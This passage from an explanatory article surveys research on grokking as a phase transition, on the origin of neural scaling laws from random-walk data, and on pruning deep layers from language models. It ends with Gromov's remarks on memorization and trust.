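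In both transformers, the researchers found attention heads that arrange numbers in circles by their modular logarithms, which suits the scaling step that both methods need. In the four-layer transformer, the final layer's activity at first depended on whether a pair shared a ratio with an example, but with more examples it came to depend on the answer itself, as modular regression would predict. The researchers found no clear sign in individual neurons of how the transformer adds examples together, so the evidence for that step is weaker than for scaling.

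The four-layer transformer also performed well on long prompts even when about 40% of the examples had wrong answers, while errors easily overwhelmed the two-layer transformer.

### Is "phase" more than a label?

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change that becomes perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. The phase diagrams from Gromov's group come from small systems, and their boundaries lie where accuracy crosses 90% or 75%. These cut-offs produce a boundary even if accuracy changes gradually. The pruning results and the switch between algorithms are better evidence of different kinds of behaviour, because they don't depend on the cut-offs.

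Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a transition mathematically for a close relative of Gromov's network. Their training adds random noise of variance σ² and runs until the weights reach equilibrium, when each possible set of weights has a definite probability. Let Φ be the squared size of a neuron's wave at one frequency. If its waves for the two input numbers are equally large, the logarithm of the probability of Φ is proportional to −P·S(Φ), where P is the modulus and

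S(Φ) = Φ − ua²Φ² + (γ/3)Φ³.

The most likely values of Φ are those where S is lowest. The first term raises S when there is a wave. The second lowers S because the wave reduces the error. The size of this second term depends on a, which measures how much of the target the network has yet to learn, and on u, which grows as the training noise falls. The third term comes from an extra form of weight decay with strength γ and keeps the wave from growing without limit.

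When u is small, S is lowest at Φ = 0, so the neuron has no wave. As u grows, a second minimum forms at large Φ and deepens until it is as low as the first. Neurons can then jump from having no wave to having a large one, with no stable size in between. This is a first-order transition, like the condensation of vapour into water.

The neurons don't all jump at once. Each jump reduces the error, so further jumps bring less benefit. Rubin and colleagues compare this to droplets in a vapour, which lower the pressure as they form and so keep the rest of the vapour from condensing. For P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, they calculated that a mixture of neurons with and without waves appears when σ² falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over that range, the remaining error shrinks by 30%. The waves have the cosine form that Gromov found. Two kinds of neurons also coexist in the label-noise study,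 but there the neurons without clean waves have memorized wrong labels.

The derivation is exact only for infinitely large networks. It uses a form of extra weight decay that simplifies the mathematics, although a more natural form gave similar results. The network also trains on the complete table, so the theory explains an abrupt change in what the neurons have learned but not the long delay in grokking.

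A true transition should get sharper as the system grows. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested this by training a small transformer on addition with values of p from 53 to 397. As p grew, the change in the transformer's internal representations became sharper and stayed near a data fraction of 0.4. The variation between runs also kept growing, whereas it would level off if the change were gradual. This is good evidence of a real transition in that transformer. Bi and colleagues could not tell whether the transition is first-order or continuous. In a continuous transition, the new pattern grows from zero without a jump.

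Physicists describe continuous transitions by numbers called critical exponents. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated these exponents for almost the same network as in the label-noise study, with p = 97, 500 neurons and a weight decay of 15. They used two methods, which agreed to within 10%. But they tested only one modulus and one width, and they treated training time as if it were a temperature, so their result doesn't rule out the first-order account.

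Grokking may not be a phase transition in every case. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarizes a rival view that compares grokking to the slow settling of glass. In this view, far more settings of the weights generalize than memorize, and no barrier keeps the network from reaching them, but it moves toward them slowly. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that the word "grokking" may cover several mechanisms, which would explain why such different theories each have some support.

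The in-context study is relevant to sudden new abilities because it shows that a transformer can gain a general method once its training includes enough different tasks. It doesn't provide a way to calculate how many tasks are enough. The researchers found by experiment that the transformers needed more tasks with moduli of 37 and 47. Rubin and colleagues can calculate where the change occurs, but only for their idealized network.

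Their derivation also bears on a dispute, noted by Chen and colleagues, over whether sudden abilities in language models are real or result from all-or-nothing scoring. It shows that a network can change abruptly without such scoring, but it can't show that a particular jump in a language model is of this kind. Greater size usually accompanies such jumps, though it had a mixed effect in the in-context study. Two layers were enough to solve some unseen tasks and four layers did so more accurately, but the six-layer transformer was the most prone to lose the ability with further training.

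## From toy models to language models: interpretation and trust

Mikhail Belkin, who studies neural network theory at the University of California, San Diego, has called modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything networks now do. In Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, he says the discovery of grokking is exciting but cautions that reverse-engineering how a network adds numbers may not reveal the general principles behind generalization.

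Gromov and his coauthors concede part of this in their own papers. Doshi and colleagues limited their label-noise study to solvable models and artificial data, though they hoped it would help later work on more realistic settings. Tianyu He and colleagues wrote that researchers still have to find out which lessons from modular arithmetic apply to realistic language models. Even within modular arithmetic, they could not work out what every part of their deeper transformers does.

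Doshi and colleagues checked whether their findings carry over to other networks. They proposed that every network that generalizes on modular addition starts by converting the numbers into waves, and that only the later steps depend on the architecture. In one-layer transformers and three-layer networks, weight decay again pushed the input weights towards high IPRs, as they expected. This is evidence that the findings transfer between networks on the same task, but extending them to language is a much larger step. Gromov has tried to take that step by training small transformers on data that gradually become more like language, and by applying a physicist's approximation directly to large language models.

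### From random walks to text

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, started with very simple data and made them more complex in steps, to find out where scaling laws come from. They wrote the laws as

L = E + A/Nᵃ and L = E + B/Dᵇ,

where L is the loss on unseen data, N is now the number of weights in the model and D the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The first formula describes larger and larger models trained on the same amount of data, and the second describes one model size trained on more and more data. E is the loss that remains however far N or D grows. Some earlier studies left E out, and in one family of open language models this nearly halves the fitted exponent.

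A popular explanation is that the power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data. Text contains several, including Zipf's law, where a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank. Theorists had shown that such patterns produce scaling laws in linear models.

To test the explanation, the team used data with no power law. They placed 53,292 links at random between 8,192 points, giving each point about 13 neighbours. A random walk on this graph moves at each step to a neighbour of the current point, chosen with equal probability. A two-layer transformer took the walks as input and predicted the next point.

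The loss still followed power laws. The average exponents were a = 1.03 for model size and b = 0.75 for data. As a check, the team also fitted exponential curves. The mean squared error of the power laws was about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data. (The paper's text claims a factor of 50 to 100 for all its data fits, which is more than its own figures for this graph imply.)

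They compared the transformer with a method simple enough to analyse exactly, which counts how often each step occurs in the walks and uses the frequencies as predictions. A point with k neighbours has k − 1 independent probabilities to estimate. After n visits to that point, the counting method's average excess loss there is about (k − 1)/2n. If the walk spends a share s of its time at the point, then n = sD, but the point also contributes only a share s of the total loss, so s cancels. Adding up all the points gives

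L ≈ E + B/D, with B = links − ½ × points.

For this graph, B is about 49,200. Ten times more data cuts the counting method's excess loss by a factor of 10, but it cuts the transformer's, which has an exponent of 0.75, by a factor of only 5.6. The power law in data is unsurprising, since counting alone produces one. But counting can't explain the transformer's lower exponent or the power law in model size.

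Putting power laws back into the data changed the exponents little. They were 0.82 and 0.74 on a graph of similar size in which a few points have very many links. The size of the graph mattered far more. With 1,000 points the exponents were 0.67 and 0.68, and with 50,000 points and 2 million links they were 2.44 and 1.36. On the largest graph, the power law in model size fitted only about three times better than an exponential. These exponents vary with the size of the graph, whereas physicists are used to exponents that stay the same when such details change.

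To move towards language, the team built a graph of word pairs from a large collection of web pages, because a random walk has the same structure as text in which each word depends only on the one before it. For the intermediate steps, they trained small transformers on the same pages and used the generated text. They also estimated the entropy of each kind of data. Entropy is lower when the preceding words make the next one easier to predict.

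| Training data | Estimated entropy | Size exponent a | Data exponent b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 3.18 | 0.50 or 0.35 | 0.41 or 0.51 |

Barkeshli and colleagues describe the size exponent as falling steadily as the data become more complex. The last step of that fall depends on how the starting weights and training steps change with the width of the model. The first value for web pages comes from the scheme used for the other three rows, and with that scheme the exponent stops falling before real text. The lower value comes from the standard scheme. Most of the fall occurs between word pairs and the text of a one-layer transformer, where words begin to depend on more than the word just before them.

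Two-layer transformers also reproduced a known disagreement about large models. An OpenAI study in 2020 concluded that developers with more computing power should use most of it to make models larger, while DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study in 2022 recommended increasing model size and data about equally. The team's results roughly matched the first recommendation when they left out the embedding weights, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, when counting the model's parameters, and roughly matched the second when they included them. Others had already proposed this explanation, but the team showed that a model with two layers and a memory of 100 tokens is enough to produce the effect. This is good evidence that some lessons from small models carry over to language.

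The random-walk experiment shows that scaling laws don't require power laws in the data, though power laws in real text could still affect the exponents. The experiment doesn't explain why a larger model reaches a lower loss in the same number of training steps. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that good weights become easier to find as models grow, or that power laws develop inside the network during training. Unlike Gromov in his work on addition, they have no formula for the trained weights. They also warn that the fitted exponents depend on the range of data used in the fit, and that the power law in model size might disappear if models of every size were trained perfectly, because small models often fail to learn solutions they could represent.

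### Removing layers from language models

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, studied existing language models by removing layers from them. Their reasoning starts from the way a transformer combines its layers. Each layer reads a list of numbers, x, and adds its own output to it. After L layers the result is

x_L = x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + … + f_{L−1}(x_{L−1}),

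where f₀ is the calculation in the first layer, f₁ the calculation in the second, and so on. If this sum had many independent terms, dropping a few would barely change it. The terms are not independent, because each layer works on the result of the layers before it. Removing an early layer therefore disturbs everything after it, while removing a late one disturbs little. The disturbance should also be small if x hardly changes across the removed layers.

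The team measured this change by the angle between x before a block of n layers and x after it:

d = (1/π) arccos( x_ℓ · x_{ℓ+n} / (|x_ℓ| |x_{ℓ+n}|) ).

The distance d is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and ½ if they are perpendicular. For each n, the team removed the block with the smallest d and joined the layers on either side of it. They then repaired the mismatch with a little further training, which they called healing. They did this with seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights.

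On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and problem-solving, accuracy stayed nearly flat as layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after removing 45–55% of the layers in Meta's 2023 Llama-2 models, about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. In most models the smallest distances were between deep layers, as the argument predicted, though the last layer was always important. A cruder method, which removed the deepest layers except the last without measuring distances, worked almost as well after healing.

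Other abilities were much less robust. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, Llama-2-70B got worse with any amount of pruning. The team thought the deep layers might be needed either for reasoning or for any answer that takes many tokens to write. To distinguish between these explanations, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU before answering. Accuracy again stayed flat at first as layers were removed, which favours the reasoning explanation. The test was weak, however, because writing out its reasoning had already lowered the unpruned model's score from about 69% to 43%.

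The residual sum is an approximation that guides an experiment and falls well short of a solvable model. It correctly suggested which layers the team could remove, but they can't use it to calculate the threshold at which accuracy collapses.

### A jump in one measure and not in another

After healing, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily as the team removed more layers, even where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Gromov and colleagues connect this to a 2023 argument by Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors that a jump in one kind of measure may not show up in another. Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability q. If q rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of a completely correct answer goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so a test that gives credit only for complete answers makes the steady improvement look sudden.

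Multiple-choice tests have a similar threshold. The model's answer is the option with the highest score, so the correct option can lose most of its lead without any change in accuracy. This explains why a single answer flips, but not why thousands of answers fail at about the same amount of pruning.

The loss before healing also suggests that the scoring rule does not fully explain the fall in accuracy. Loss is a continuous measure, yet it rose sharply at about the same point as accuracy fell, so something in the models did break there. Healing repaired the prediction of ordinary text but did not restore accuracy. Gromov and colleagues list the reason for this difference among their open questions.

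### How newer models use their layers

The thresholds come from models that are now several generations old, but later studies found the same general pattern in newer ones. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama-2, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, without healing. For most of the deep layers, the removal made little difference to MMLU accuracy. Using Gromov's angular distance, they also found that nearly half the layers in Qwen3-8B were less than 0.2, or 36 degrees, from the layer before.

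Sun and colleagues blame a common design called pre-layer normalization, which rescales the input to each layer's calculation but not the running sum. The sum grows from layer to layer, so each new contribution changes its direction less. To test this, they trained two small models that differed only in where the normalization happened. With the older design, which normalizes after each layer's contribution, the deep layers mattered most and the early ones could be removed.

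In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked more closely at what the deep layers do, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. When they skipped a layer in the second half of the model, the prediction of the current token got worse, but the computation for later tokens hardly changed. They concluded that these layers mostly refine the current prediction and don't produce intermediate results for later use. They also found no sign that models used their deep layers more for harder mathematics problems or for questions with more steps.

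This complicates the suggestion that deep layers are for reasoning. Pruning them harms performance on mathematics, yet the model doesn't seem to use them for the later steps of a long calculation. Both results could hold if arithmetic depends more on precise predictions, since one wrong digit makes an answer wrong. Csordás and colleagues also used only 10 or 20 problems for many of their measurements, so their evidence is limited. Small transformers that they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps, so the architecture allows it.

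In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) returned to the physicist's method of comparing a toy model with real data. They fitted about 200 training results from the Chinchilla study and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls roughly as one over the number of layers, with an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. This is expected if most layers make similar corrections with independent errors, because the mean squared error of an average of ℓ independent estimates falls as 1/ℓ.

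In their toy model, a network with 128 layers generated data for shallower networks to learn. The exponent was 1 when the 128 layers were unrelated, but rose to 3 with enough training when they all shared the same weights, so that the calculation developed smoothly. Successive layers in real language models also make largely unrelated changes, which fits the averaging explanation, though Liu and colleagues call it only probable. If they are right, the terms in the residual sum are closer to independent than Gromov and colleagues had assumed, which would explain why a model can lose so many of them.

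More recent work has tried to make better use of depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) confirms the problem in models that differed only in having between 12 and 32 layers. Sun and colleagues had proposed shrinking the normalized input to layer ℓ by a factor of √ℓ, which lowered the loss in models of up to 7 billion weights. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this change did not increase the use of deep layers, whereas adding layers gradually during training did. In *SiameseNorm* (2026), a different arrangement of the normalization meant that removing a layer hurt performance more, especially on arithmetic.

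*LayerRoPE* (2026) reports the deepest of these tests, with models of up to 512 layers. Models with pre-layer normalization improved up to 256 layers but were worse at 512, while two other designs improved at every depth. Deep layers therefore seem to be weak largely because of how developers build and train transformers. A threshold like the one in Llama-2 describes a particular family of models and is a poor guide to the next family.

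### Gromov's remarks on trust

Gromov's remarks relevant to trust come mostly from the opening pages of technical papers, where he and his colleagues explain why they did an experiment. In the label-noise paper, they start from the difficulty of telling memorization from understanding, but also point out that memorization in language models is not always a fault. A model needs to remember some facts to answer accurately, but reproducing its training data word for word can threaten people's privacy.

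In his 2024 talk abstract, Gromov also calls sudden gains in ability unpredictable and uncontrollable. The layer-pruning paper ends with the more basic open question of whether language models store knowledge in their early layers, their middle layers or throughout. Both points are about what researchers can't yet measure or forecast, not about danger or policy.

The pruning results are strong evidence that a model can score well on one test despite serious damage. Anyone who compresses a model and checks only its general knowledge could miss the damage to its mathematical ability.

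The healed loss did not reflect the collapse in accuracy, but this is only indirect evidence that scaling laws can't predict sudden changes in ability. Gromov's team removed layers from large models and did not test whether the results behave like smaller models trained from scratch.

The most ambitious inference is that researchers could find and remove the parts of a language model that memorize, as Doshi and colleagues did with neurons in the addition network. Their method relied on Gromov's formula, and nobody has such a formula for most of what a language model does.
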